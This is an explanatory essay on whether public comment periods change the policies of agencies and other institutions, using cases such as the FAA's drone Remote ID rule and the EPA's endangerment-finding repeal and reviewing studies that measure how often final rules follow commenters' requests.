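# Do Public Comment Periods Change the Policies of Powerful Institutions?

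## What is a public comment period, and what is it supposed to do?

A public comment period is a time, usually several weeks, when an institution invites anyone to comment in writing on a planned decision before it becomes final. Governments use comment periods most. Federal agencies in the United States have had to hold them on most new regulations since 1946, and the European Commission holds a longer series of them when it prepares laws. Companies and online platforms also hold them on their own rules, as do AI companies that publish an account of how their models should behave. The institution that asks for comments also decides what to do with them, and researchers have disagreed for years about how much the comments change its decisions.

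### One rule, from draft to court

In 2019, people on the ground in the United States could rarely tell whose small drone was flying overhead. Owners had to mark a registration number on the outside, but it was legible only from close up. On 31 December the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, published a draft regulation to fix this, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2019). Drones would have to transmit an identifying number along with their own position and their operator's, which the FAA compared to a digital license plate. The draft had two channels for this data, a radio signal that any suitable phone nearby could pick up and an internet connection to a private company, which would keep the data for six months.

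Anyone could comment until 2 March 2020, and about 53,000 comments arrived, many from people who flew drones as a hobby. Commenters strongly criticized the internet channel. They pointed out that large parts of the rural US have no reliable signal, and that these areas are often the safest places to fly. Some worried that a cyberattack on the service companies could ground drones across the country, including those that emergency crews use. The American Civil Liberties Union objected on grounds of privacy and cost. Others estimated that adding a drone to a mobile data plan would cost $30 to $70 a month. Some police agencies said they could manage with the radio signal alone for now.

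The FAA published the final rule, *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), on 15 January 2021 without the internet requirement. The FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2021) lists that deletion first among the major changes. The agency also dropped a plan to make hobbyists register each drone separately, and it let owners fit a broadcast module to drones they already had. Its estimate of the rule's net cost over ten years fell from about $582 million to $227 million. In a long preamble, the FAA replied to the objections by group and admitted that it had not foreseen many of the difficulties with the internet channel.

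The FAA replied to other requests but changed little in response. Many hobby flyers asked to be exempt from the rule, but the FAA disagreed and kept them in, writing that hobby flights make up a significant share of drone traffic. The big change also met opposition. Aviation Today (2021) reported that Wing, a drone-delivery company, opposed the final rule because it left out the internet channel.

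Tyler Brennan, who owned a drone shop, then sued to have the rule struck down. He argued, among other things, that the FAA had not dealt adequately with certain comments. A federal appeals court rejected his challenge. In *Brennan v. Dickson*, Judge Pillard (2022) held that an agency need not respond to purely speculative comments, and that the FAA had met its legal duty by considering the 53,000 comments and explaining its choices in detail.

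This example illustrates the process well, but it isn't typical. Steven Balla, a political scientist at George Washington University, said on the Regulatory Transparency Project's podcast *Deep Dive Episode 151* that most proposed rules have drawn a few dozen comments, and a couple of hundred at most. Most of those come from companies and advocacy groups that deal with the agency regularly.

### What a US agency has to do

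The FAA was following the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA). Under the APA, an agency publishes a notice of what it proposes, then lets interested people send in, in the words of the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, "written data, views, or arguments". After considering the relevant material, the agency issues the rule with a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose. Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking, and the two texts the proposed rule and the final rule. An agency may skip the procedure if it has good cause to find public comment impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest.

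The Act sets no minimum length for a comment period. A 1993 presidential order described 60 days as the minimum for a meaningful opportunity to comment on most rules, and the FAA allowed 62. Many agencies allow less time. Balla (2011), in *Public Commenting on Federal Agency Regulations*, found 703 comment periods in twelve days' issues of the 2010 Federal Register, the government's official gazette. Their median length was 32 days and their mean was 39.

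Most of the work happens before and after the comment period. *What Happens to a Public Comment After It Is Submitted* (Gehrke and Paz, 2024) describes the process at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). A working group drawn from across the agency spends two or three years on a major draft, talking to interest groups along the way, and clears the text with the White House before the public sees it. The EPA then opens a docket, the public file that holds the proposal, its supporting analyses and, later, the comments.

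After the comment period closes, staff or hired contractors bundle the form letters together. They split long submissions and send each part to the specialist responsible for that section of the rule. Contractors sometimes misread a comment or send it to the wrong place. The specialist then asks whether the agency had already considered the point, whether evidence or reasoning supports it, and whether the agency could act on it. A vague comment may get no reply, and a bare opinion may get a sentence of disagreement. Data that the agency did not have when it wrote the draft gets much more attention.

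According to Gehrke and Paz, many final rules differ from their drafts in meaningful technical or legal detail, but seldom in basic approach. The procedure discourages bigger changes because an agency must open a second comment period on the revision if its final text strays too far from what the public could have foreseen. Brennan also argued that the final rule had strayed too far, citing the add-on module among other things. Pillard answered that the module was a logical outgrowth of the proposal.

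### Other ways to ask

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, starts asking for comments before it has written a draft. It first publishes a call for evidence, which describes the problem, the objectives and the policy options and explains why the EU should act, according to the Commission's *Planning and proposing law*. *No Further Comment* (Balla and Bunea, 2026) gives the usual timetable as four weeks for the call, twelve weeks for a public consultation by online questionnaire, and eight more weeks for feedback once the commissioners have adopted a proposal. The call and the questionnaire open together by default, for twelve weeks in all, according to the Commission's *Stakeholder consultation* (2023).

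Feedback on a proposal the European Commission has adopted resembles an American comment period but serves a different purpose, because the Commission has already settled its text. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, will amend the proposal and decide on it. An American agency can still change its text after the comments come in, and it issues the binding rule itself. The Brussels Times' *Public invited to weigh in on EU energy and tyre labelling overhaul* (2026) reports that the Commission adopted a draft law on labels on 24 June and that the public had until 15 October to respond.

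The Commission also sets these stages largely through its own guidelines, and it can shorten the stages. Balla and Bunea write that in 2025 it dropped the twelve-week consultation for some packages of fast-tracked law. In April 2026 it announced in *A Simpler, Clearer and Better Enforced EU Rulebook* that it would try to consult the public only once on each initiative, by call for evidence or by questionnaire. It may also shorten the questionnaire period from twelve weeks to as few as six when it is running other consultations on the same initiative.

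Companies have even more freedom than federal agencies, because no law comparable to the APA requires a social network or an AI developer to ask outsiders about its own rules. The company chooses the question and how long to accept comments. It can keep the comments private, and it need not explain what it did with them. Some companies may still run the process conscientiously, but a commenter who gets no answer cannot complain to a court, as Brennan did.

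### Four jobs

People expect a comment period to serve four purposes, and they disagree about whether comments "work" partly because they have different purposes in mind.

The least controversial purpose is to bring in information. Reeve Bull was then research director of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies agency procedure. He argued on the Regulatory Transparency Project podcast that the APA's framers clearly had this purpose in mind, because people throughout society know things that an agency does not. The drone flyer, for example, knows that the local field has no phone signal.

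A comment period can also show how strongly people feel. Bull observed that people tend to treat a comment as a vote for or against, while agencies mostly want facts and arguments. When the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic, it received more than 20 million comments. Millions of those were fraudulent or computer-generated, and the law gave the agency very little guidance on how much weight to give the rest. A large number of comments can still have effects beyond the rule itself. Balla noted in the same discussion that it can give friendly officials political cover, put pressure on hostile ones, and let a campaign group show its members that it is working for them.

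An agency that expects a lawsuit also uses the comment period to build a record it can defend in court. Gehrke and Paz describe EPA lawyers who read the submissions for signs of litigation and check the agency's replies for weak reasoning. Industry bodies and large environmental groups know this, and write long, detailed comments partly to prepare for a lawsuit.

Finally, a comment period may make a decision easier to accept, including for people who opposed it. Balla and Bunea count democratic legitimacy among the benefits. They add that requiring public comment makes it harder for a new government to reverse its predecessor's policy quickly, so rules last longer and businesses can plan around them.

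An institution can build an excellent record, and win a fair amount of acceptance, without changing its policy. People who have been heard and given reasons may accept a decision they still dislike. A recent EPA rule is close to a pure example of record-building. In 2009 the agency formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health, and this "endangerment finding" became the legal basis for its limits on vehicle emissions. In 2025 it proposed to rescind the finding. According to the National Law Review, the agency took comments for 52 days, received about 572,000 of them, and heard testimony from more than 600 people. In February 2026 the EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) repealed the finding and all the greenhouse gas standards for vehicles.

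The EPA went ahead with the repeal but changed its argument for it. The proposal had cited a disputed Energy Department report, which held that others were overstating the dangers of climate change. The EPA left the report out of the final rule because of "concerns raised by some commenters", as quoted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *Trump EPA Dropped Controversial DOE Report From Endangerment Finding Repeal*. The proposal had also offered a scientific rationale as an alternative to the legal one. According to *Regulatory Reset*, a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the final rule rests solely on the view that the agency lacks authority under the Clean Air Act. The EPA's administrator "continues to harbor concerns" about the science in the 2009 analysis, according to a line of the final rule quoted by the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. The critics seem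 to have led the EPA to drop one of its weaker arguments. Although they almost certainly didn't intend it, that may well have made the repeal easier to defend in court.

### Change, match and influence

Asking whether comments "made a difference" therefore runs several things together. The drone rule and the EPA repeal help to pull them apart.

A *procedural response* means that the institution mentions or answers a comment, whether or not anything else happens. The hobby flyers who wanted an exemption got a procedural response, and so did the EPA's critics. A *substantive change* means that the content of the policy changes, not only its wording or the explanation for it. The removal of the internet requirement is a substantive change because drone owners no longer have to meet it. Dropping the Energy Department report doesn't count, since the repeal has the same effect without it.

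Change is the easiest of the three levels to establish, because anyone can compare the proposed rule with the final one. But a change may please the commenters, annoy them or have nothing to do with them. The next level is a *match*, meaning that the final policy agrees with what a particular commenter asked for. When the FAA dropped the internet channel, the result matched what the American Civil Liberties Union wanted and went against what Wing wanted. Commenters on a contested rule ask for opposing things, so almost every outcome, including no change, will match what one of them wanted.

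*Influence* is a much stronger claim. It means that the policy differs from what it would have been without the comments. Even for the drone rule, this is unclear. The FAA credited the comments, but it also says that in early 2020 it brought together a group of companies to work out how the internet service would run, and that they raised technical problems it had not anticipated. An industry advisory committee had earlier failed to agree on radio or internet, and the FAA had put both in the draft as a compromise. The 53,000 comments may have been decisive, or the companies' report may have been enough by itself, in which case the final rule matched what the hobby flyers wanted but their comments did not influence it. The preamble cannot settle the matter, because an agency that expects a lawsuit has a strong reason to show that it listened.

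Comments can also influence a rule without changing its text. For example, supportive comments might persuade an agency to keep part of a draft it was unsure about. Comparing the proposed and final rules would miss this influence.

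## How could anyone tell that a comment changed a policy?

To show that a comment influenced a rule, a researcher would have to compare the final rule with the one the agency would have issued if nobody had written in. Nobody sees that other rule. The political scientist Rachel Potter has called the search for lobbying's influence "a notoriously elusive exercise" for this reason. Devin Judge-Lord quotes the line in *Policy Influence*, a chapter of his dissertation on public pressure campaigns. Many studies compare the final rule with the draft instead, but the draft can be a poor substitute.

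### When the draft misleads

Suppose an agency is setting a limit on a chemical in factory wastewater, where a lower number is stricter. It wants a limit of 70, but it expects manufacturers to object to whatever it publishes, so it proposes 50. The manufacturers object, the agency appears to give way, and the final limit is 70. The limit has moved by 20 in the direction the manufacturers wanted, but their letters had no influence, because the agency would have issued 70 anyway.

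Now suppose the agency wants 50. It knows that manufacturers will send in cost data and perhaps sue, so it proposes 70. Hardly anyone objects, and 70 becomes the final limit. The limit didn't change during the comment period, but it is 20 higher than it would have been without one. No particular letter caused the increase, because the agency was reacting to letters it expected.

| | Limit without comments | Draft | Final rule | Text moves by | Influence |
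|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 50 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Over-proposal | 70 | 50 | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Anticipation | 50 | 70 | 70 | 0 | 20 |

The public file would contain the same draft and final rule in the persuasion case and the over-proposal case. Only the agency knows the number in the first column, and it has little reason to publish it.

The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* repeats Stuart Shapiro's 2007 suggestion that agencies may "over-propose" so that they can look responsive once the public objects. It adds that agencies may also look for requests that would not change the core of the rule, and grant those. It offers both as possible explanations and does not estimate how common either is.

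The Federal Reserve's cap on debit-card fees shows how hard it is to tell whether comments changed a policy. In late 2010 the staff of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, proposed to cap the fee that banks collect on a debit-card purchase at 12 cents. The final cap was about 21 cents. Libgober (2020), in *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking*, traces both numbers to a survey of 131 banks that the staff ran before they published the draft. Twelve cents was the median bank's cost per transaction, and 21 cents was the cost at the 80th percentile. The staff therefore had the higher number before any comments arrived, although nothing in Libgober's account suggests that they had planned to move to it. Between the draft and the final rule, about 11,000 comments arrived, Congress held hearings, a repeal bill nearly passed the Senate, and the Federal Reserve's governors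 voiced doubts. Libgober thinks the pressure mattered, but the change in the cap cannot show how much of that pressure came from the comments.

### Libgober's model

Brian Libgober, the political scientist who studied the debit-card rule, also wrote a formal model of the problem, *Strategic Proposals, Endogenous Comments, and Bias in Rulemaking* (2020). In the model, agencies choose their drafts strategically, and comments are "endogenous", meaning that whether a group writes depends on what it expects to gain. *Formalizing the Theory*, an appendix to Judge-Lord's dissertation, describes how the model worked in a 2018 working paper.

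The agency moves first, by publishing a draft. It has its own preferred policy, but it also cares, to different degrees, about what each affected group wants. It doesn't know exactly what they want, so it has to guess. The groups know what they want and how much the agency cares about them.

Each group then decides whether to comment. Writing a letter takes time and money, but it lets the agency learn what the group wants. If the group stays silent, the agency has to rely on its guess. The group therefore writes only when it expects the letter to improve the final policy, from its point of view, enough to justify the time and money. Last, the agency weighs what it has learned and issues the final rule.

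With a single group, the agency's dissatisfaction with a final policy x can be written as

a₀x² + a₁(x − p)²

The agency's ideal policy is 0, the group's is p, and a₀ and a₁ are the weights the agency gives to its own view and to the group's. Each additional group adds another term like the one containing p. The agency's best choice is x = a₁p / (a₀ + a₁), a weighted average of the two ideal policies, which is halfway between them if the weights are equal.

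Suppose the group wants a policy of 40. If it writes, the agency settles on 20. If it stays silent and the agency guesses that it wants only 20, the final policy is 10. The group measures its loss as the squared distance between the final policy and the one it wants, so a letter cuts that loss from 900 to 400. The group will write if writing adds less than 500 to its loss. The letter's influence is 10, the difference between the two final policies.

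The draft plays no part in that calculation. If the agency publishes its best guess, it will propose 10, the text will move by 10, and a researcher who compares the draft with the final rule will measure the letter's effect correctly. But if the agency publishes its own ideal of 0, perhaps to provoke the group into writing, the text will move by 20, and the same comparison will give twice the letter's real effect. The comparison works only when the draft is the rule the agency would have issued without any comments, and agencies don't have to publish that rule. The law requires a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of its draft, which limits how far the two texts can differ, but they can still differ considerably.

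In the model, a group can also do well without commenting. If the agency had guessed correctly that the group wanted 40, it would have settled on 20 without a letter, and the group would have saved its money. A researcher who looked only at letters would miss a group the agency had already accommodated.

Judge-Lord's main objection is that the model predicts too much success. If groups know exactly how much the agency cares about them, and comment only to change the policy, then no group would send a comment that fails. Yet plenty of rules attract comments and don't change. He proposes two changes to the model. In the first, how much the agency cares about a group can shift during the comment period, because the group persuades officials that it deserves more or because members of Congress get involved, so groups can't be sure whether a comment will work. In the second, groups benefit from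 commenting even when they lose, for example by satisfying their members or preserving their right to sue.

His corrections matter for anyone counting wins and losses. A group that writes only when it expects to win can have a much higher success rate than one that writes to please its members, even if their letters would influence the agency equally.

### What researchers measure

Since researchers can't observe the missing rule, they measure things that ought to go along with influence. Each measure has its own blind spots.

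One approach is to list what the letters ask for and check the final rule. Libgober did this for 215 letters that listed companies sent to the Federal Reserve about rules under the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 law that overhauled US financial regulation. The letters ran to more than 4,000 pages, so he took the first three requests in each and coded them as granted in full, granted with minor or major qualifications, or denied. About three quarters of the letters won at least something. Hand-coding captures the direction of a change and is a good test of whether the final rule matches a request. It can't separate a concession from something the agency was going to do anyway, and it treats a small clarification and a major exemption as one request each. The results also depend on how much companies ask for, and a company can inflate its request just as an agency can inflate its draft. PlainsCapital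 Bank asked for one proposal to be "abandoned in its entirety", and a refusal there doesn't show that the bank got nothing it cared about.

Judge-Lord codes whole coalitions instead of individual letters, because an environmental group's lawyers and its email campaigners may be working for the same outcome. He also distinguishes lobbying success, meaning a match between what a coalition asked for and the final policy, from influence. He notes that studies comparing texts have to assume some link between the two.

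Another approach is to count the comments an agency cites in its own explanation of a policy. This mostly picks up procedural responses. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) notes that agencies often cite comments they go on to reject. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, describe a study by Love of 854 federal rules, in which roughly two thirds of the citations came with no change to the rule's text in response.

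In *Comments that Count*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2026) link citations to particular changes in 25 corporate-governance rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, using more than 6,600 letters about those rules. For each material change between draft and final rule, they found the letters that the SEC cited in discussing it, usually in footnotes, and checked whether the change went the way each letter's writer wanted. This is a much better measure than a raw count of citations. But the SEC still chooses whom to cite, and a company that wrote a letter may also have had a private meeting. Du and colleagues accept this, and treat the letter as the visible part of a wider effort to influence the agency.

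Software that looks for shared wording can cover far more rules than human readers can. In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues measured how closely an agency's discussion in a final rule resembled firms' comments. *Participatory Inequality*, a study of financial regulation, searched the preambles of final rules for text from comments. Du and colleagues object that similarity shows the agency paid attention to a firm's argument, not that it agreed. A discussion that restates an argument to reject it will also score as similar.

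In the master's thesis *From Proposal to Policy*, Shatilov (2024) compared draft rules with final rules and checked how often the words that differed appeared in comments. Revisions tended to be larger when commenters had paid more attention to the passages that later changed. But the size of an edit is a poor guide to its legal effect. Changing 50 to 70 alters one digit and could save an industry millions of dollars, while reorganising a section may alter thousands of words without changing anyone's duties. Fan and Yao checked a text-similarity program against human readers who hadn't seen its answers, and found it unreliable at telling editorial changes from substantive ones.

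Fan and Yao split EPA rules into individual obligations, each stating something that someone must, must not or may do, and used a language model to match comments to the obligations they discussed. The agency could keep each obligation, edit its wording, change its substance or drop it. Studying individual obligations suits the way people comment, since they rarely object to a 200-page rule as a whole. But the method starts from the published draft, so it can't detect requirements that the agency dropped before publication because it expected opposition.

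Share prices provide evidence from outside the documents. Libgober identified the minute at which the Federal Reserve announced 52 proposed rules and 37 final ones, and tracked the lobbying companies' shares for the next three hours. Investors have money at stake and judge the rule as a whole, including provisions that a text comparison might rank as minor. He also used the prices to check his hand-coding. An hour after a final rule came out, shares of companies that had won some concession were doing better than shares of companies whose requests the Federal Reserve had denied. He found no such unusual movements at randomly chosen times. However, only listed companies have share prices, and prices move only on news, so a concession that investors already expect won't show up.

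Du and colleagues test for over-proposal, which they call "regulatory theater". If the SEC had always planned to soften its drafts and investors knew it, the final rule should not have moved prices. But over three days, shares fell by about 0.7% at companies whose letters had won changes that favoured managers, and rose by about 0.7% at comparable companies whose letters had not. This is good evidence against over-proposal that investors knew about, but weaker evidence against over-proposal that the SEC kept secret, which would also have surprised them.

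### Contentious rules

Even with a perfect measure of change, comparing rules can mislead researchers. Rules that are novel or would impose large costs attract more comments. Agencies are also more likely to revise these rules, because the drafts were rougher, the politics were harder or new evidence was arriving anyway. Comments and revisions then rise together even if neither causes the other.

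In a hypothetical example of this effect, two rules have 100 obligations each. In the contentious rule, 80 obligations draw heavy comment, and the agency revises 70% of the obligations, at the same rate whether or not they drew heavy comment. In the quiet rule, 10 draw heavy comment, and the agency revises 30%, again at the same rate for both groups. Across both rules, the agency has revised 66% of the heavily commented obligations and 37% of the others, even though the comments had no effect.

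Fan and Yao's real data look rather like this. Across 12,243 obligations in 29 EPA rulemakings, the agency revised 69.0% of those that five or more commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Within the same rulemaking, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the heavily commented obligations, but the confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the data are compatible with no effect and with a large one. Most of the revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. A clearer result within rulemakings would have been better evidence that comments cause revisions, but it would not have been conclusive, because a badly drafted provision will attract both complaints and corrections.

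### Closer to cause and effect

The cleanest test would be a randomised trial, in which an agency took comments on a random selection of drafts and not on the rest. The APA would rarely allow that. A natural experiment would instead rely on an accident unrelated to the rule, such as a technical failure that cut a comment period short. Libgober thought both kinds of experiment unlikely in important areas of policy.

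US agencies issue many rules without taking comments, but comparing these with rules that went through comment would mix the effect of comments with the agencies' reasons for avoiding them. In *Strategic Avoidance and Rulemaking Procedures*, Carroll and Rothenberg (2020) explain that agencies frequently claim a rule is exempt and that courts typically agree. They describe the decision to make this claim as strategic, depending on how burdensome the procedure would be for the agency and how far the policy it wants differs from what would be best for society. An agency might skip comments because a rule is trivial, or because it expects the comments to be damaging.

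Comparing long comment periods with short ones has the same problem. *Feasibility and Feedback* (2026) models agencies as choosing the length of the comment period together with the content of the draft.

Libgober paired each company that lobbied with a similar competitor that did not, based on size, political spending, the number of lawyers among its directors and senior managers, and the number of analysts who followed it. JP Morgan's best match was Bank of America for one rule and Citigroup for another. Some pairs were much less similar, such as Spain's Banco Santander and Australia's Westpac. After final rules came out, commenters' shares moved almost exactly like those of their closest silent competitors, though they did better than those of silent competitors as a whole.

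That could mean that commenting achieved nothing, or that it achieved something for everybody. If one bank's letter persuades the Federal Reserve to delay a rule for the whole industry, the silent bank gains as much as the one that wrote the letter, and the comparison shows no difference. Libgober raises this free-rider problem himself, and he says it is speculative, "although plausible", that firms did well because they lobbied.

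Judge-Lord tries another comparison, following the same organisation across several rules to see whether it wins more often when its coalition runs a public campaign. This avoids comparing a rich trade association with a small charity. But organisations still choose which rules to fight, and Judge-Lord writes in the *Conclusion* to his dissertation that groups' targets are correlated with their chances of success.

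## Do US federal rules change in line with comments?

Proposed rules usually change before they become final, and many of the changes match a commenter's request. The evidence that comments caused those changes is much weaker. For a long time, researchers disagreed even about how often agencies changed a rule after reading the comments, because studies counted different things and most covered no more than a few dozen rules.

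### The older disagreement

In 1992 E. Donald Elliott, a former general counsel of the EPA, compared public comment to "Kabuki theater", a performance in which agencies do little about the public's concerns. Cass Sunstein, who ran the White House office that reviews agencies' rules from 2009 to 2012, has argued from experience that comments are critically important to what agencies decide. In his 2013 study for the Mercatus Center, *When Will They Listen?*, Rutgers University professor Stuart Shapiro reports both views and the research up to that point.

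Most of that research tended to support Elliott's view. Marissa Golden (1998) studied 11 rules from three agencies by reading the agencies' published explanations and interviewing officials. She found that comments were unlikely to lead to significant changes, although agencies did seem to change a rule when commenters agreed that it needed changing. William West (2004) studied 42 rules in a similar way. Sixteen changed significantly but not fundamentally, and he could not tell whether comments had caused those changes. He thought the comment period came too late to be of much use, and that it mainly served to show politicians what their constituents wanted.

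Susan Yackee (2006) was more positive. She studied 40 rulemakings at four agencies and concluded that interest groups' comments "can and often do affect the content of final government regulations". The rules she studied had a low public profile, and she acknowledged that her conclusion might not hold for prominent ones.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. West asked whether a rule had changed significantly. But a long rule can contain hundreds of requirements, so an agency can change it noticeably and still refuse most of what commenters asked for. Shapiro's results also depend heavily on whether we count rules or the points commenters raised. All 12 rules he studied changed in some way, but the agencies agreed with only 42% of the points.

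### Clarifications are easier to win

Shapiro studied whether agencies behave differently when many people are watching. He chose rules that seven agencies made final between late 2008 and late 2011, each with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year. The rules drew an average of 1,126 comments each. Agencies usually group comments by issue in the explanation that accompanies a final rule, so two research assistants listed all 708 issues in these explanations and recorded what the commenters wanted on each and how the agency answered.

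The 42% slightly overstates how often the text changed. In 9% of the cases where the agency agreed, it did not change the rule, either because it thought the draft already met the concern or because the law prevented the change. Commenters therefore got a change on about 38% of issues.

Agencies agreed with 54% of commenters' requests to clarify the draft, but with only 38% of requests to change the policy. They accepted 35% of requests for stricter regulation and 41% of requests for looser regulation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Shapiro's team could classify the agency's response to 619 critical points, and in 178 of them (29%) the agency agreed to change the policy rather than just clarify the draft.

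A clarification can matter a lot to the person who asks for it. A small manufacturer may need to know whether a rule on "facilities" covers its warehouse. But agencies give up little by clarifying, since officials rarely want their own rule to be unclear. Counting clarifications together with changes in substance therefore overstates how willing agencies are to change their minds.

Agencies accepted legal objections least often, agreeing with only 6 of 42. Shapiro had expected the opposite, on the theory that an agency facing a lawsuit would concede. After reading the comments, he thought the reason was that commenters who cited the law tended to argue that the whole rule, or a large part of it, was invalid, and the agency had probably considered that question before it published the draft. Agencies used an average of 552 words to reject a legal argument, compared with 207 for other points,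 though a few very long replies account for the difference.

The study relies on the agencies' own explanations, which is an important weakness. Each agency decides which comments raise an issue, how to describe the request, and whether to say that a comment persuaded it. Shapiro also left out four rules with more than 2,500 comments each because they would have taken too long to code.

### How much of a draft survives

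Newer studies cover far more text. Their software works through the draft obligation by obligation and looks for each one in the final rule.

In *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* (2026), Andrew Leahey, who teaches law at Drexel University, compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions, using federal documents from 2016 to 2026. Only 32% of the proposed obligations survived. Roughly 13,700 disappeared, and about 2,050 reappeared in modified form. The final rules also contained about 6,700 obligations with no counterpart in the proposals. Surviving obligations hardly ever changed in force, for example from "must" to "may". Leahey concludes that the process works more like a filter than like line-by-line editing.

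Leahey's software compares grammar, however. It breaks "the operator must inspect the equipment" into the actor, the verb "must", the action and the object, and looks for a similar combination in the final rule. If a draft says "the operator must inspect the equipment every month" and the final rule says "monthly equipment inspections are required", the duty is the same, but the software could record one obligation lost and another gained. Some of the 13,700 lost obligations and 6,700 new ones are therefore probably the same obligations in different words. Leahey accepts that the measure tracks structure, not meaning, but adds that a heavy rewrite can still matter because courts read regulations closely.

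Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026) adapted Leahey's method for *DOCKET*, a dataset of federal rules and comments, and found a survival rate of 57%. They used language models to extract the provisions and to judge whether a provision in the draft and one in the final rule were the same. They counted permissions, conditions and exceptions as provisions, as well as duties.

The two rates differ partly because they define survival differently. Spangher and colleagues' 57% combines provisions that the agency left unchanged, about 49%, with provisions it modified, about 8%. Leahey's 32% covers obligations that remained recognisable in their structure. A language model can also identify a duty after the agency has rewritten the sentence. The mix of rules differs too. The FAA and the EPA issued about 60% of the proposed rules in DOCKET, and many of the FAA's are narrow safety orders for one aircraft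 model, which probably change less than major regulations do.

Fan and Yao, whose study of EPA rules covers 2010 to 2022, show how far the choice of method can move the result.

| Study | Rules compared | Test for a counterpart in the final rule | Proposed text with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leahey | 954 pairs, 2016–2026 | Similar sentence structure | 32% |
| Spangher and colleagues | 6,954 dockets, 2016–2026 | A language model judges that the two provisions correspond | 57% |
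| Fan and Yao | 29 EPA rulemakings, 2010–2022 | Similar wording anywhere in the final rule | 98% |

The last row may understate how much the EPA drops, because Fan and Yao's software treats an obligation as dropped only if nothing in the final rule scores above a fairly low similarity threshold. In a long rule about one industry, most sentences will resemble some other sentence. When Fan and Yao required the match to be in the same numbered section, the share of obligations that the software classed as substantively modified rose from 27.4% to 61.8%, mainly because the EPA often renumbers sections.

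All three studies found that at least half of what the agencies proposed did not reach the final rule in its original form. But when Spangher and colleagues sorted their modified provisions by type, 39% were only cosmetic edits or clarified definitions, and another 24% were errors in which the software had paired provisions on different topics. DOCKET also contains similar numbers of additions (about 71,900) and deletions (about 70,300), which is roughly what one would expect if the model had often failed to recognise a rewritten provision and counted it as both.

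The amount of change also varies by agency. Leahey found that 57% of obligations survived in Treasury rules and 19% in Interior Department rules. He suggests that possible reasons include how technical the subject is and how much an agency revises its draft before publishing it. An agency that has spent years consulting the affected companies may change little after the comment period without having ignored the comments.

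These survival rates are calculated without using the comments, so they would be the same if agencies ignored every comment and made the same revisions for their own reasons.

### Do the changes match the comments?

To find out whether rules move towards what commenters want, researchers have to match comments to the text of the rules. DOCKET, the largest attempt so far, contains 42.3 million comments from 44 agencies. However, 30.6 million of those went to the Federal Communications Commission, and Spangher and colleagues have not yet matched them to its rules. The results below come from roughly 8.3 million comments at other agencies that their software could read.

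The researchers first grouped near-identical letters, so that a campaign of 50,000 copies counts once. A language model then split the remaining comments into 13.6 million separate claims. One comment from the American Civil Liberties Union, about exempting a Homeland Security database from parts of the Privacy Act, became five claims. Other software linked these claims to provisions in the draft rule, to the agency's published replies and to provisions in the final rule.

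About 18% of the comments link to an agency reply. In those replies, the agency agreed 25% of the time, agreed in part 11% of the time, and disagreed 35% of the time. In the rest, it mostly acknowledged the comment without taking a side, or its position was unclear. Shapiro's assistants had read a dozen rules by hand and found agreement on 42% of issues. The results are roughly similar, which is reassuring because the methods and rules are quite different.

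An agency could say it agrees with a comment and then do nothing, so Spangher and colleagues also looked for commenters' own language in the rules. They took 1,000 cases in which the software had already linked a claim to a provision of the final rule. The agency had modified a provision from the draft in 800 of them and added a new one in the other 200. The researchers then used a language model to judge what had happened to the commenter's point.

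| Outcome | Modified provisions | Added provisions |
|---|---|---|
| The agency adopted specific wording from the comment | 10.8% | 26.0% |
| The agency met the concern in its own words | 11.8% | 32.0% |

In the remaining cases, the comment only shared a topic with the provision, or the agency had rejected the request. Rejections made up 35.4% of the whole sample, and the two kinds of success together made up 29.6%. Added provisions probably do better because an agency needs more language to write something new than to adjust an existing sentence.

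These figures do not mean that agencies adopt the wording of one comment in ten, because the sample contains only claims that the software had already linked to a provision. Even if each of the software's roughly 494,000 links involved a different claim, fewer than 4% of the 13.6 million claims would have one. Some of the unlinked claims concern rules that the agency never finished, and others are too general to link to any provision. The sample also misses some successes. It leaves out provisions that agencies kept unchanged, which supporters may have helped to preserve, and provisions that agencies dropped, as opponents wanted.

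The model's labels seem reasonably sound. A person checked 70 cases without seeing the model's answers and confirmed 80% of those in which the model had found borrowed wording. The checker also found borrowed wording in most of the cases where the model had found none, so the model may be undercounting.

Some of the strongest examples are substantial. The Department of Transportation proposed that airlines tell passengers when staff had loaded and unloaded their wheelchairs. A commenter argued that this might be technically difficult and expensive, and that airlines should only have to tell passengers if a wheelchair had not been loaded. The final provision partly follows the comment, requiring airlines to say, before the cabin door closes, whether the wheelchair is on board and whether it was too big or heavy for the flight. The Department of Agriculture had proposed nothing about enrichment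 for captive birds, but included it in the final rule after a commenter said that humane care required it. Other examples are tiny, such as a change to how a safety order cites part of a maintenance bulletin for Bombardier aircraft.

Borrowed wording is better evidence of influence than an ordinary match because it suggests that an official read the comment and used it, but it can still mislead. The FAA once proposed a restricted area of airspace that could be active on any weekday between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m. A commenter wrote that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary flight restriction would be more suitable. The final rule limited the area to 36 days a year, and DOCKET lists this among its best examples of a comment's language entering a rule. But the commenter seems to have been quoting somebody else's estimate, and the FAA still created the restricted area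 instead of using a temporary flight restriction.

The evidence from Spangher and colleagues supports the claim that agencies often use what commenters send them, but not their broader conclusion that comments "substantially affect the trajectory of regulations". An agency may have heard the same suggestion in a meeting, or its staff may already have planned the change and only borrowed wording from a comment.

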